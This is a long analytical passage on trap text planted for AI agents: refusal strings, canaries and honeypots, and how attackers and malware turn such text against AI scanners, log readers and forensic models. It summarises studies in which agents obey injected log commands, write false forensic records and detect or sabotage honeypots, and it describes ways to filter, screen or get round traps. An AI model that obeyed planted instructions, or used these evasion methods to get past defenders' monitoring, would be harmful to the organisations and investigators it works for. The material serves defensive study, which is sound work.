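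$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

Assuming that legitimate users never touch decoys means setting *f* to zero, so every alert would indicate an attack. But when hostile sessions are this rare, raising *f* from zero to half a percent changes an alert from nearly conclusive to nearly always wrong.

Nobody has published the value of *f* for trap strings in a working company. Tracebit scores new traps by how many objectives the attacking agent reaches, so its scores don't cover agents doing legitimate work. Ghifiardi lists the lack of representative benign traffic among the gaps between his lab and a real system. A researcher would need about 300,000 benign sessions in which no trap fired to be 95% confident that a rate is below 0.001%.

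Evidence from a related defence suggests that it is unwise to guess how often trap text will affect harmless readers. Some companies run detectors that check everything an agent reads for prompt injections. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured their false alarms and found that detectors flagged anywhere from 0% to over 90% of harmless tool results. A detector called ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool results in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks. Testing it only on ordinary text would have suggested that false alarms were rare.

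Small false-positive rates also add up over a session. Another detector, Wolf Defender, flagged 0.9% of the AgentDojo results, which stopped 3.1% of the tasks. These percentages don't carry over to traps, because detectors misjudge ordinary text, while a trap string has to be read before it can affect anyone. But they are a good reason to count false positives per task, on the kind of work a company's agents do.

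A company can estimate how often legitimate clients would read a trap before it plants anything risky. It can put an ordinary canary in the same place for a few months and trace each alert to its source. Each alert from a legitimate client represents a session that a refusal string might have interrupted. The count will be somewhat too high, because some of those clients will not use a language model.

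### When a trap with false alarms is still worth having

A trap that is usually wrong can still be a good bargain if mistakes are cheap. Let *L* be the loss from a successful attack, *d* the chance that the trap prevents that loss in a hostile session, and *H* the average harm each time the trap hits a benign session. The trap is worth deploying, leaving aside what it costs to install, if

$$p\,d\,L > (1-p)\,f\,H$$

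The left side is the loss the trap prevents in an average session, and the right side is the harm it does. In the invented example, suppose an attack costs the freight company $100,000 and the trap prevents half of such losses. If 1 session in 10,000 is hostile, the trap saves an average of $5 per session.

| Benign sessions hit | Firings that are attacks | Average harm per session at $50 a hit | Average harm per session at $50,000 a hit |
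|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.8% | $0.25 | $250 |
| 0.001% | 90% | $0.0005 | $0.50 |

At a benign hit rate of 0.5%, the trap breaks even when a benign hit costs about $1,000. A hit might cost only $50 if an engineer has to spend half an hour restarting a job. The trap then saves twenty times what it costs, even though more than 98% of its firings are false alarms. But if a hit halts the repair of the booking system and the company loses an afternoon's business, it might cost $50,000, and the trap would then cost fifty times what it saves.

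A company that estimates the average cost of a hit from routine jobs may get too low a figure. The agents most likely to read rarely used parts of a system are those investigating a failure or recovering from an attack, and interrupting them costs the most. If a thousand hits cost $50 each, one more that costs $50,000 roughly doubles the average.

The value of *d* should include only losses that the company's other defences would not have prevented. In Ghifiardi's comparison with hardening, the honeytoken prevented no additional thefts, so *d* would be zero. Even cheap false alarms would then outweigh the benefit, unless the company valued the detection separately.

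An ordinary canary already provides an alert, and a false alarm takes up only the time needed to investigate it. A company considering adding a refusal string to a canary should compare the extra attacks the string would stop with the legitimate work it would interrupt. If staff reliably respond to alerts within a few minutes, the string may add little. It is more useful at night and at weekends, when an attacking agent could finish before anyone reads the alert.

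### How defenders can reduce the harm

A trap placed in an entry that no routine task needs will seldom stop a maintenance agent. But a decoy is useless if attackers never find it, and Tracebit also says that it puts decoys where an attacker would expect them, with names and contents that match the surroundings. Moving a trap away from ordinary work therefore tends to lower both *f* and *d*.

The best places for traps are those that someone exploring the whole account will reach but someone with a specific job will not. Some products, though, put traps where ordinary automation runs. Tracebit's integration with GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically, places fake credentials in the environment of every job. It raises an alert only when someone tries to use one, so a job that prints its settings to a log would not trigger it. Waiting until a credential is used,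 or until an actual attack as Mantis does, is a much better safeguard than triggering when the trap is read. Refusal strings take effect as soon as a model reads them, but the defender can withhold them until a client has done something hostile.

Tracebit also suggests aiming strings at models that the defender doesn't use. A company whose staff work with Claude could plant the politically sensitive strings that stop Chinese models. Tracebit found that its July strings had no effect on Qwen, another Chinese model, which is some evidence that strings can be this selective. But a company that did this would lose protection against attackers who use Claude, as the group behind the September 2025 campaign did. It would also have to know which models its contractors and software suppliers use, and check again whenever one of them switched.

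Newer strings may affect models from more developers. In September 2026, Tracebit stopped Qwen with a planted instruction to halt. Nothing obvious limits this method to one developer's models, and Tracebit hasn't reported testing it on benign agents that run on other developers' models.

A company's own model might also stop because of the wording around the sensitive subject. Tracebit often combined its subjects with standard prompt-injection phrases, and some models trained to resist injections overreact to such phrases. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that small models trained with a method called StruQ refused about 70% of harmless samples that contained trigger words, such as documentation on how to "ignore" spaces when comparing files. With another method, SecAlign, the rate was 3 to 7% on general samples but 45 to 65% on those about security. The test had only 61 harmless samples,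 and larger models may do better. Still, a company should test a string on its own agents before relying on the claim that it affects only other people's.

Encoding the trap text helps people more than agents. An employee who opens a secret and finds a paragraph about dangerous biology may well be alarmed, so Tracebit tried writing its strings in base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits. A person would see only gibberish. In early tests, models recognised the encoding, decoded it and still triggered their guardrails in about 90% of cases. A benign agent would decode the string just as an attacker's would. Encoding may also lead a person to think that the value is a real key, or to ask an AI assistant what it means.

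An allowlist names clients that the trap should leave alone, such as the backup service. This works well for blocks, because the defender's software carries them out and can check who the client is. It works less well for refusal strings, because the model will read the text once the store returns it, whoever the client is. The defender would have to deny allowlisted clients permission to open the decoy, or return something harmless to them. An intruder who steals an allowlisted client's credentials also gets its exemption, so it is safer to keep the alert for these clients and switch off only the automatic response.

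Short, reversible blocks limit the harm if other safeguards fail. Ghifiardi recommends treating a client's use of the bait as strong but not conclusive evidence of an attack, and favours responses like his 15-minute block on a single client. In one of his engagements, the service blocked three attacking agents within a minute of showing them the bait and refused their next 58 requests, while the other agents kept their access. Staff can use the 15 minutes to find out who the client is and extend the block if necessary.

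The block has to apply to the right client. Ghifiardi gave every agent a signed identity, but a company that identifies clients by network address could block a whole office that shares an address. Roh and colleagues tell operators to expect some false positives and to keep a way to release a client from the copy.

None of these remedies does much about false documents. For those, the security team needs to keep a list of its own decoys outside the system, where an intruder can't read it, and check the list before acting on any review or test.

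### Markers that only label AI-written code

Two Linux projects use planted instructions in a way that does almost no damage when they catch a harmless agent. Many code repositories contain a file called AGENTS.md, which holds instructions for AI coding agents. The one in systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, began as ordinary guidance. An earlier version points agents to the project's documentation and asks maintainers to add a rule only after they have seen an agent get something wrong.

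Whittaker (2026), in *systemd 262 Released with Static PID 1, Intel TDX, TPM Improvements*, describes a canary added to systemd in version 262, from September 2026, for AI-generated contributions that no person has properly reviewed. Churchill (2026), in *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys*, explains that an agent that changes any source file must also add a note at the top of the project's README file. The note asks the contributor to delete it by hand to confirm that they have reviewed the changes. If the note is still there when a contribution arrives, the maintainers can infer that nobody reviewed the changes.

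NetworkManager, which handles network connections on Linux, uses a different marker. Its AGENTS.md tells agents to include an obscure word for a book thief in any message they write to the project, and an automatic check searches for the word. Neither project bans AI-written code.

These are identifying traps, but their main readers are harmless agents. An agent that reads one still finishes its task and keeps its access. A careful contributor who forgets to delete the systemd note loses about a minute, so the projects can accept that every AI-assisted contribution triggers the trap. A refusal string in the same file would stop those contributors' agents from working at all.

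The labels are also easy to avoid. Churchill argues that an agent must either follow the file and label itself or break the project's rules. But breaking the rules leaves no visible trace here. An agent can ignore the file or delete the label, and a person can delete the label without reading the code. The labels catch careless contributors whose agents follow the file, but a contribution without a label could still be written entirely by a machine.

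## When trap text is turned against defenders

A refusal string affects whichever model reads it, including a defender's. Security teams now use LLMs to check software packages for malware, sort alerts and summarise logs. Anyone who can get a refusal string into that material can stop the defender's model, just as Tracebit stopped attackers' agents. Malware authors were the first to try this, as Tracebit noted when it announced its context bombs, citing cases from two security companies, Check Point and Socket.

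### Malware with messages for AI analysts

In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded a program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. Check Point's *In the Wild* (2025) describes text in the program meant to make any AI model reading the code forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point gave the program to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the text and continued the analysis. The program was half finished and displayed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone, so it may have been an experiment.

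Similar attempts have also done badly. The security company Koi caught a malicious JavaScript package because it contained a line assuring AI tools that the code was legitimate, which is the kind of text Koi's scanner looks for. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception*, from April 2026, describes early tests on short pieces of malicious code, in which heavy-handed claims of safety made most of the weaker models more likely to flag the code. Those tests didn't cover longer programs or claims scattered through a file. Still, honest programmers rarely write notes telling an AI reviewer that their code is safe, so such a note is a good reason to examine the code more closely.

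A refusal string avoids this problem because it doesn't have to convince the model of anything. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* (June 2026) describes malicious packages in PyPI, the main public library of Python software, that used a script to steal passwords and cloud keys from programmers' machines. The script opened with a long comment containing fake system instructions and material on forbidden subjects. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) identifies those subjects as nuclear and biological weapons. The comment doesn't affect how the script runs, but a model analysing the file reads it.

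Socket did not report testing whether the comment stopped any model. Its AI scanner correctly analysed one of the packages, but that package did not include the script with the comment, so this doesn't show that the scanner could resist it. Socket also points out that conventional malware detection, which uses no language model, still works on these files.

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) reports such a test, run for the software security company JFrog on a sample from the same wider campaign. Claude's guardrails blocked the analysis in every set-up: the chatbot, the programming interface and Claude Code. Gemini's guardrails blocked it through the programming interface but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and identified both the planted text and the malicious code. Cohen does not state the number of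 runs, so it is unclear how consistent these results are.

In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the suspicious code before a separate safety filter replaced its answer with a refusal. A more capable model behind the same filter would have been just as vulnerable. Claude and Gemini, the two models that Tracebit's strings stopped most completely, were also the only ones that this malware could stop from answering.

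Malware authors may also have an easier task than defenders. Tracebit's strings had to work in the middle of a long attack, but a package scanner often reads one file in a fresh context, and the malware author controls everything in that file.

The malware then gets through if the scanning software treats a refusal as "nothing found". Cohen recommends treating a refusal as inconclusive, sending the file to another kind of analysis, and counting the planted text as evidence of malice. A scanner that follows this advice may also flag a defender's own refusal strings as signs of an attack.

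### The test string that Anthropic documented

For a time, a fixed string could make Claude refuse without any text about weapons. Anthropic's developer documentation still included the string in September 2025 so that programmers could test how their software handled refusals. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026) compares the string to the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by design so that users can test them.

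The string also worked in material other people had written. The blogger Aphyr, tired of AI-written spam, added it to every page of a website. Claude then ended conversations in which a user asked about those pages. But Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, and in Aphyr's tests the string worked only when the page marked it as computer code.

*The Refusal String Attack*, from March 2026, describes a more hostile use. Using only a Wikipedia account, someone placed the string on an AI agent's talk page, and the agent's session ended every time it fetched the page.

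In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Frichette lists other ways a refusal string can reach an application, including support tickets, company documents, error logs and group chats. One copy of the string in a saved conversation can stop an application from working until someone removes the copy. Frichette also suggests that a customer could plant the string in their own sessions to disable a bot that enforces the service's rules. The customer would be using the string much as a defender does, but to avoid oversight.

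The string no longer works. Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched it by May 2026. By then Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* had stopped listing it, and Anthropic's current documentation doesn't list it either. Aphyr's pages, and any decoy that relied on the same string, lost this protection even though their owners changed nothing. Claude's filters still refuse forbidden material, so Anthropic has removed only the easiest way to trigger a refusal.

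### How a trap spreads into logs and tickets

A defender's own refusal string can cause the same trouble without any malice. Suppose the intruder at the freight company runs its agent on a company server that it has taken over:

1. The agent opens the decoy secret, and the server records the agent's output, including the string.
2. Logging software copies that record to the company's central log store.
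3. An AI tool that triages alerts (sorts them by urgency) reads the record to explain the canary's alert, and refuses to continue.
4. An analyst pastes the same lines into a ticket, and the assistant that summarises tickets refuses too.
5. A week later, a forensic examiner copies the server's disk and asks a model to reconstruct the break-in. The disk also contains the string.

As with backups, no canary covers these copies, so each refusal can look like an unrelated fault. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik warns that an auditing agent stopped this way collects no evidence. Tracebit's screening adds to the risk because it favors strings that work late in a long attack, and these may well work deep in a long log too.

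Nobody has published a test of refusal strings spreading through a company in this way. The closest evidence is about instructions planted in logs, which an AI tool might follow when it reads them.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested whether AI agents that debug cloud systems would run commands planted in the logs they read. Attackers can plant such text easily because applications often log user input that causes an error. Shah wrote 32 malicious log entries and 10 harmless ones, placed them in real Amazon cloud resources, and gave them to eight models. Each model read each entry five times under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 160 malicious trials per model per set. The test software intercepted every command before it could run.

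The table shows the results when Shah told the agents they could investigate and fix problems. The first column of figures counts a trial only if the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one exactly.

| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Detected the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% |
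| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% |

The middle column needs to be compared with the results for harmless entries, because some models issue dangerous commands even when the logs are harmless. Opus did so in 18% of those trials, so its 15.6% isn't evidence that the planted text made it more reckless overall. Sonnet never did, which makes its 19.4% more worrying. It detected most of the injections and never issued a planted command, but the surrounding text still seems to have led it to issue risky commands of its own.

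Wording made a large difference. In all five trials, GPT-4o resisted an entry that openly announced an override, but when another entry presented the planted command as a step from a company procedure, it issued the command all five times. A defender who makes a trap look like ordinary operational text to fool attackers also makes it more convincing to the company's own agents.

This matters most for counter-attack traps. In its active mode, Mantis induces an agent to fetch and run a script. Six of Shah's malicious entries planted commands of this general kind, and six of the eight models issued at least one. A company's debugging agent could find Mantis's text in a log long after the attack and run the script itself, possibly with more access than the intruder had. Mantis sends the text only after an attack begins, but this doesn't limit who reads the log later.

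Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 malicious entries, Google's detected none, and Amazon's doesn't inspect tool results. Shah found that Microsoft's and Google's filters caught the same commands without the surrounding log formatting.

Telling the agents to investigate but not to carry out fixes worked much better. Llama still issued the planted command in 30% of trials, but no other model did so in more than 2%. Shah gave the agents unusually broad permissions, and several of the models were already old when he tested them in April 2026. His confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because five readings of the same entry aren't five independent tests. Even so, limiting what an agent may do protects against planted commands, though not against a refusal string, which takes effect as soon as the agent reads it.

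### When the trap becomes evidence

A forensic examiner is even less free to avoid trap text than a debugging agent is. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a suspect plants text for the examiner's AI to read. They created disk images (complete copies of a disk), each containing invented evidence and a planted note, then had a small open model, Gemma 4 12B, examine them through the forensic program Autopsy.

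They reported one run of each of three attacks, and all three succeeded:

- A note claimed that two photographs of rhinoceroses showed triceratops. The model answered that the case contained no rhinoceros pictures and gave the note as its reason.
- A note asked for a written record that the disk was faulty and its data unreliable. The model searched for a folder it could write to on the examiner's computer and saved the false record there.
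- A note asked the model to contact a web address before reporting its findings, which could alert a suspect. The model considered whether this was an attack, then made the request anyway.

These three runs on a small model show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would work. In wider tests, the attacks often failed because the model never found the note, and they succeeded less often on larger models. The file and network attacks also needed permissions that the examiner had to grant.

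The false claim about the photographs is the closest of the three to a misleading trap, such as Tracebit's fake penetration-test report. It worked because the model could not view the pictures. When the researchers gave it a tool to do so, it correctly flagged that the pictures contradicted the note. Someone examining the freight company's disk would need a similar independent check on the fake report, such as the security team's list of its own decoys.

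Hidden text can also create what Breitinger and colleagues call a "perception gap", where the same evidence appears differently to the model, the examiner and the forensic software. Mantis creates such a gap by design, hiding its injected text from people while leaving it readable to agents. An examiner might therefore see a model behave oddly and find nothing on the screen to explain it.

A company knows exactly what its own traps say, so it can filter that text out of the copies it gives to AI tools and keep the original records intact as evidence. The filter also has to recognise encoded versions and fragments of the text. Outside investigators and insurers won't have the filter, so the company has to warn them before they give the data to a model.

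### Whether to publish working strings

Tracebit removed the sensitive wording from the examples in its July 2026 paper but put the raw strings on GitHub "for everyone's use". It said it would add new ones as it found them.

The best argument for publishing trap strings is that defenders need to read them to check them. Tracebit's results depended on particular strings. Without them, an outside researcher couldn't repeat the experiment, and a company couldn't find out whether a string would stop its own triage tools. Malware authors already knew the method, and anyone can find public collections of unsafe prompts, so publishing gives away less than it otherwise would. A trap also works only if attackers read it. Once an agent has opened the decoy, its operator may have a copy of the string, which would then no longer be secret for any other company using it.

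The best argument against publishing the strings is that screening them was harder than coming up with the general idea. Tracebit published the strings that passed, sorted by the models they affect, and so gave malware authors the results of that work. A malware author who wants to disable a company's AI log reader can now start with tested text. Publication also helps people who write filters to protect attacking agents from trap text, since exact matches are the easiest to filter.

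A reader complained to Aphyr that publicising Anthropic's test string would lead someone to write a tool that removed it, and Aphyr replied that Anthropic had already published it. The reader's worry was reasonable, because a coding-session transcript on Traces describes an open-source AI assistant whose code strips out the string.

Strings about dangerous biology would be harder to disable than Tracebit's. Anthropic could disable its test string without making Claude less safe, because the string was only for testing, but it can't simply stop Claude from refusing dangerous biological requests. A model's developer may eventually get better at telling a request for help from a passage in a log, but a published string on such a subject could remain useful to attackers for a long time before then.

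The case for publishing Tracebit's method and results is therefore much stronger than the case for publishing every working string. Tracebit could have given the strings to model developers and to defenders who asked, allowing outside testing without making them public. That would have slowed attackers only until they collected the strings from decoys, and Tracebit, which sells the product, would have decided who could check its claims. A company planting traps now can best use the published strings to test its own tools. A private variant would be harder for an attacker to recognise, but the company would have to test it again, because small changes in wording can determine whether a string works.

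## How attackers recognise and remove traps

To get past a trap string, an attacker may have to notice that it exists, work out which part of it affects the agent, and then neutralise it. An attacker can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next. An agent can describe a file as an obvious trap and open it anyway. A refusal string can stop even an agent that has correctly identified it. An attacker can also neutralise a trap without noticing it, for example by using a model that has no guardrails.

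### What a halted run shows the operator

Refusal strings are the easiest traps to identify afterwards. The harness's log ends with a tool result followed by a refusal, so the operator can see what the model read last. The provider's response may also include the policy category. The operator also learns that the secret was a decoy, that opening it probably raised an alert, and that the stolen key may soon stop working.

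Identifying the exact words that caused the refusal is harder, but the operator seldom needs to, because the next run can skip that secret or the harness can discard the whole result. The exact trigger matters mainly to an operator who wants to recognise variants of the string on other companies' systems.

When Schneier wrote about Tracebit's strings, a reader commented that the strings would be very short-lived because attackers would check their logs and add filters. This seems likely for an operator who follows each run closely, but someone who attacks thousands of companies automatically may see only that more runs are failing.

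Misleading traps leave less evidence. An agent that believes Tracebit's fake penetration-test report stops early and may tell its operator that the remaining targets are canaries. The log looks like an ordinary unsuccessful run, and to notice the trap the operator would have to doubt a document that convinced the agent. A trap that obtains the model's name may leave no sign, since the agent gets what it asked for and carries on.

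Traps that openly give the agent an instruction are much easier to notice. Pasquini and colleagues planted a published prompt injection on a fake service that asked visiting agents to report which model and harness they ran on. In all 21 runs that the researchers analysed for suspicion, the agent called the text a prompt injection during the attack. In 12 of them, it then called the machine a honeypot or trap because of the text. The agents kept attacking but told their operators, who would not have needed to study the logs to find out. One agent advised flagging the address as an intentional trap in the final report.

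### How often models notice traps

The largest comparison between models and people is *Honeyquest for LLMs*, a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton that *Hacking the Hackers* summarises. Each of the 21 models received 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and web server logs, and marked the lines it would attack and the lines that looked like traps. The human comparison group was 47 red-teamers who had answered the same kind of questions in an earlier study.

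The models chose to attack the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for the humans. They were also better at finding real weaknesses, with 77.6% correct against 44%. Recognising a trap did little to protect them. When a model's reasoning mentioned a possible trap, the model still marked it for attack 73.4% of the time and avoided it only 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a trap in 98% of its reasoning and Llama 4 Maverick in only 10%, yet they chose to attack the bait at similar rates, 73% and 68%.

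These figures probably overstate how careless a real attacking agent would be. The security blogger hrbrmstr points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (2026) that each model answered one fixed prompt in a single turn, with no tools or memory. Such a test has no penalty for marking a suspicious line, so a model has little reason to leave one out. In a real intrusion, opening a canary can end the attack, and an agent can leave suspicious items until last.

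In the summary's own figures, newer models took the bait less often than older ones from the same developer, although the summary concludes that more capable models are no better at resisting it. The rate fell from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Opus 4.8, and from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. This comparison covers only five models, and even the newest took the bait about twice as often as the humans. Still, defenders shouldn't assume that models will keep taking bait they have noticed.

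The evidence on how suspicion affects attackers also conflicts. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes the Tularosa study, in which 130 professional red-teamers made less progress when they knew that deception might be present, even if they couldn't identify the decoys. Tracebit repeated the experiment with AI attackers. According to hrbrmstr, a warning about possible decoys sharply reduced their success, including that of Opus 4.7. This result and the Honeyquest result could both be right, because suspicion may make an agent more hesitant over a long attack without changing which lines it marks in a single answer. The Honeyquest researchers called for further work on whether the difference comes from the environment, the prompts or the kinds of deception.

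### When the attacker knows what to look for

An attacker can put known ways to detect honeypots in the agent's prompt instead of relying on the model to detect them unaided. Researchers have studied these methods for years, and *SoK* (Bridges, Muñoz and Henriksson, 2025) classifies them by whether a honeypot run by a language model could evade them.

Cordeiro and colleagues tested how much that helps. They ran their attack agent, Rouxii, against three free, publicly available honeypots. Cowrie imitates a login server, Conpot imitates industrial controllers, and GasPot imitates the gauges on fuel tanks. Two versions of the agent used the same three open models and the same probing tools. One received only the raw results of its probes, while the other also received an explanation of which results reveal these honeypots.

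The agent identified 189 of 1,008 honeypots (19%) without the explanation and 979 (97%) with it. Nearly every probe of the industrial honeypots turned up telltale signs with or without the explanation, so better evidence doesn't account for the difference. The uninformed agent still identified only 11% of these honeypots. It did much better on the login server, where one model noticed that nonsensical usernames and passwords worked.

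The 97% figure comes from a test in which the agent had clues describing the products it was probing. The experiment shows that published knowledge about a honeypot can make an agent good at spotting it without retraining. It doesn't show that agents would spot a trap that nobody has described. A canary in a real cloud secret store is also harder to spot than an imitation server, because the store is genuine and the agent can judge only by the entry's name, contents and surroundings.

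False alarms were rare where the researchers could measure them. On a real login server, the informed agent wrongly reported a honeypot in 1 of 142 cases, compared with 7 of 142 for the uninformed one. But the test included no real industrial equipment, so an agent that called every industrial device a honeypot would have scored perfectly on the industrial cases, which made up most of the 1,008.

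The agent that was warned about honeypots dropped 40.1% of the targets it had planned to attack, compared with 23.0% for the agent that was not warned. The warned agent still recommended attacking 21% of the targets it had itself identified as honeypots.

Rouxii can sabotage the honeypots it detects, and the informed agent chose to do so in 655 of 663 decisions. The researchers had found a flaw that made Conpot stop responding while its network ports still appeared open, and Conpot's log recorded nothing. (They reported the flaws they found to the maintainers.) An attacker who recognises such a honeypot could therefore stop it from recording anything further. An alert from a cloud provider's access log is harder to suppress, because the log is kept outside the decoy.

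*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, September 2026) describes a thief that checked for traps but fell for them anyway. Over six days, six machines in Google's cloud searched hrbrmstr's honeypots for credentials. Each run began with a request that hrbrmstr identifies as a canary detector, yet the thief still took more than fifty sets of fake Amazon credentials. On the first day, it tried stolen credentials on Amazon's cheapest AI model within ten seconds of taking them. Amazon denied all nineteen requests, and the attempts set off an alert.

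The thief ran a script, and nothing in the report shows that an LLM chose its actions. The case is still relevant to agents because it shows that checking a credential differs from checking a server. An attacker can recognise a trap server by its responses, but a well-made honeytoken looks like any other key, and the surest way to find out whether it works is to use it, which raises the alert.

### Filtering, screening and switching models

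Attackers have several general ways to neutralise trap text, and each works on some kinds of trap and not others.

| Countermeasure | Traps it can defeat | Traps likely to survive | Main cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering tool output | Known refusal strings and injections | New wording, false documents | Loss of useful data |
| Screening by a second model | Instructions in misleading, identifying and counter-attack traps, perhaps refusal strings | False documents, requests that look like part of a service | An extra model call for each result |
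| Changing model or provider | Refusal strings chosen for the first model | Strings that also affect the second model, many false documents | Lost time, perhaps a weaker model |
| Using a model without guardrails | Refusal strings | Misleading, identifying and counter-attack traps | Often some loss of ability |
| Using a model trained to resist injection | Instructions in misleading, identifying and counter-attack traps | Refusal strings, false documents | Usually a model with guardrails |

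None of these countermeasures cancels the alert from a canary that fires when read, because the store has already logged the request. To avoid the alert, the agent has to recognise the decoy without opening it. A honeytoken that raises an alert only when used is easier to evade, because the agent can read it safely and decide not to try it.

Filtering is easy when the attacker already has the exact string, as with the open-source assistant that strips out Anthropic's old test string. Broader filters interfere more with the attack, because an attacking agent has to read unfamiliar files and secrets to do its job. A filter that discards everything unusual will discard some of the material the agent is looking for.

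A filter can also help identify the attacker. Pasquini and colleagues identify harnesses with a fake service that checks whether credentials are masked, how long the harness waits for a delayed answer, and whether it sends several requests at once. Using these clues, fixed rules identified the right one of four harnesses in 92% of runs. An uncommon filter may stop a refusal string but also make the harness easier to recognise.

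A second model can catch wording that an exact filter would miss. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for protecting legitimate agents, but an attacker could use one too. The second model reads each tool result before the agent does and decides whether it contains an injected instruction. If it does, the model copies out the instruction, ordinary software deletes the matching text, and the agent continues with the rest.

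In 629 test cases from AgentDojo, the injections succeeded 54.5% of the time without a defence and never when GPT-4.1 screened the results. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean results. The older GPT-3.5 let 6.8% of the injections succeed and wrongly flagged 11.2% of clean results, so an attacker who screens with a cheap model can lose a good deal of real data.

These tests used injected instructions, so they don't show how well screening would work on refusal strings. The screening model also has to read the string, which may trigger its own guardrails and make it refuse. A refusal there does less damage than one in the agent's main context, but the harness still has to do without the text or risk passing it to the agent. Screening should do little against a false document. The screening model looks for instructions that conflict with the agent's task, whereas a fake report about which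 resources are canaries contains information that would appear useful for that task.

An attacker can get round a refusal string aimed at one model by switching to another model or provider, but switching takes time and the new model may be weaker. If the harness passes the old context to the new model, the string is included, and the defender may have planted strings for both models.

Switching is a less predictable way round misleading traps. Astra was the most resistant model in Tracebit's October study. In November, Tracebit planted nine traps, again including the fake report, and ran the models in a modified copy of the ARTEX attack framework. Astra reached an objective in none of its ten runs, down from eight, while GLM rose from two of ten to five of nine. The samples are small, and other details of the two tests may have differed, but an attacker can't assume that a model that resisted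 the traps in one harness will resist them in another.

### Models without guardrails

Whether Schneier is right that more attackers will use models without guardrails depends partly on what they give up by doing so.

One way to get such a model is abliteration, which removes a model's refusals. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reports that this is an uncertain process for the largest models and often makes them perform worse. The altered models can also behave differently from the originals. Worse performance may not matter to an attacker with a simple job, but it makes the agent less useful for a long intrusion.

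Most other traps, such as false documents and fake credentials, can still work on a model without guardrails because they don't depend on a refusal. In the Honeyquest comparison, two open models adapted for security work, WhiteRabbitNeo and Foundation-Sec, took the bait 72% and 63% of the time and rarely mentioned traps. One reader replied to Schneier that models without guardrails might even be easier to subvert with injected instructions.

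A Google DeepMind study gives that suggestion some support. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that fixed injections stopped working on the leading models around mid-2025. They therefore tested adaptive injections, which an attacker keeps revising in response to the target model's behaviour.

They built 100 scenarios in which a model carries out an ordinary task, such as booking a tutoring session, and the last tool result contains the injection. The injection succeeds if the model then makes a specific, unrelated tool call, such as recording someone's vital signs. The researchers chose harmless actions so that a model couldn't pass the test just by recognising that an action was dangerous. Teams of AI agents write the injections, see how each one scores, and share notes on what works.

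Even the most robust models remained vulnerable to the strongest teams, and every target's resistance fell as the agents writing the injections became more capable. The targets included four versions of Gemini, tested without the protections that Google adds outside the model. Resistance was very low in the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. Anyone can download such models and run them privately, so an attacker who wants no guardrails would naturally start with them. The study didn't test versions with their refusals removed, but there is no obvious reason why removing refusals would make a model better at resisting injections.

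These results seem to conflict with those of Pasquini and colleagues, who asked agents for their names. Their published injection obtained a true name in none of 30 runs, and GLM-5.3 was one of the five models they tested. The injection probably failed because its wording was fixed and well known. GLM-5.3 can recognise a standard injection and still be vulnerable to one that other agents have refined over many attempts.

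Adaptive injection would be harder for defenders than it was for the researchers, whose agents could see how the target responded to each version and try again. A defender usually plants a text in advance, doesn't know the attacker's instructions or harness, and may get only one chance before the operator finds out. The defender can refine the text beforehand on models that attackers are likely to use, but has to repeat the work as models and harnesses change.

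Model developers train their models to resist injected instructions in order to protect ordinary customers, and attackers who use those models benefit too. This training doesn't remove the guardrails that refusal strings rely on, so a leading commercial model is better protected against planted instructions but still exposed to refusal strings. An open model with its guardrails stripped out is generally less vulnerable to refusal strings but more vulnerable to planted instructions. A defender who doesn't know which kind of model an attacker will use therefore has a reason to plant more than one kind of trap.

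### Traps that need no injected instruction

Several newer designs avoid recognisable instructions by making the trap look like part of the system under attack. *AgentSnare* (2026) describes a system that builds its decoys during the attack. The system chooses each new fake file or service based on what the agent has done so far, and checks that it fits what the agent has already seen. In tests of four attacker models on 15 vulnerable web applications, with three attempts per combination, no agent verifiably exploited a real target.

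Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, were less successful at keeping agents away from the real target. They put a fake entry point beside a vulnerable one and used a language model to answer whatever the agent tried there. If the agent persisted, the fake entry point indicated that privileged access required an API key, the credential that software uses to reach a paid service. They wanted the agent to find its operator's key and send it.

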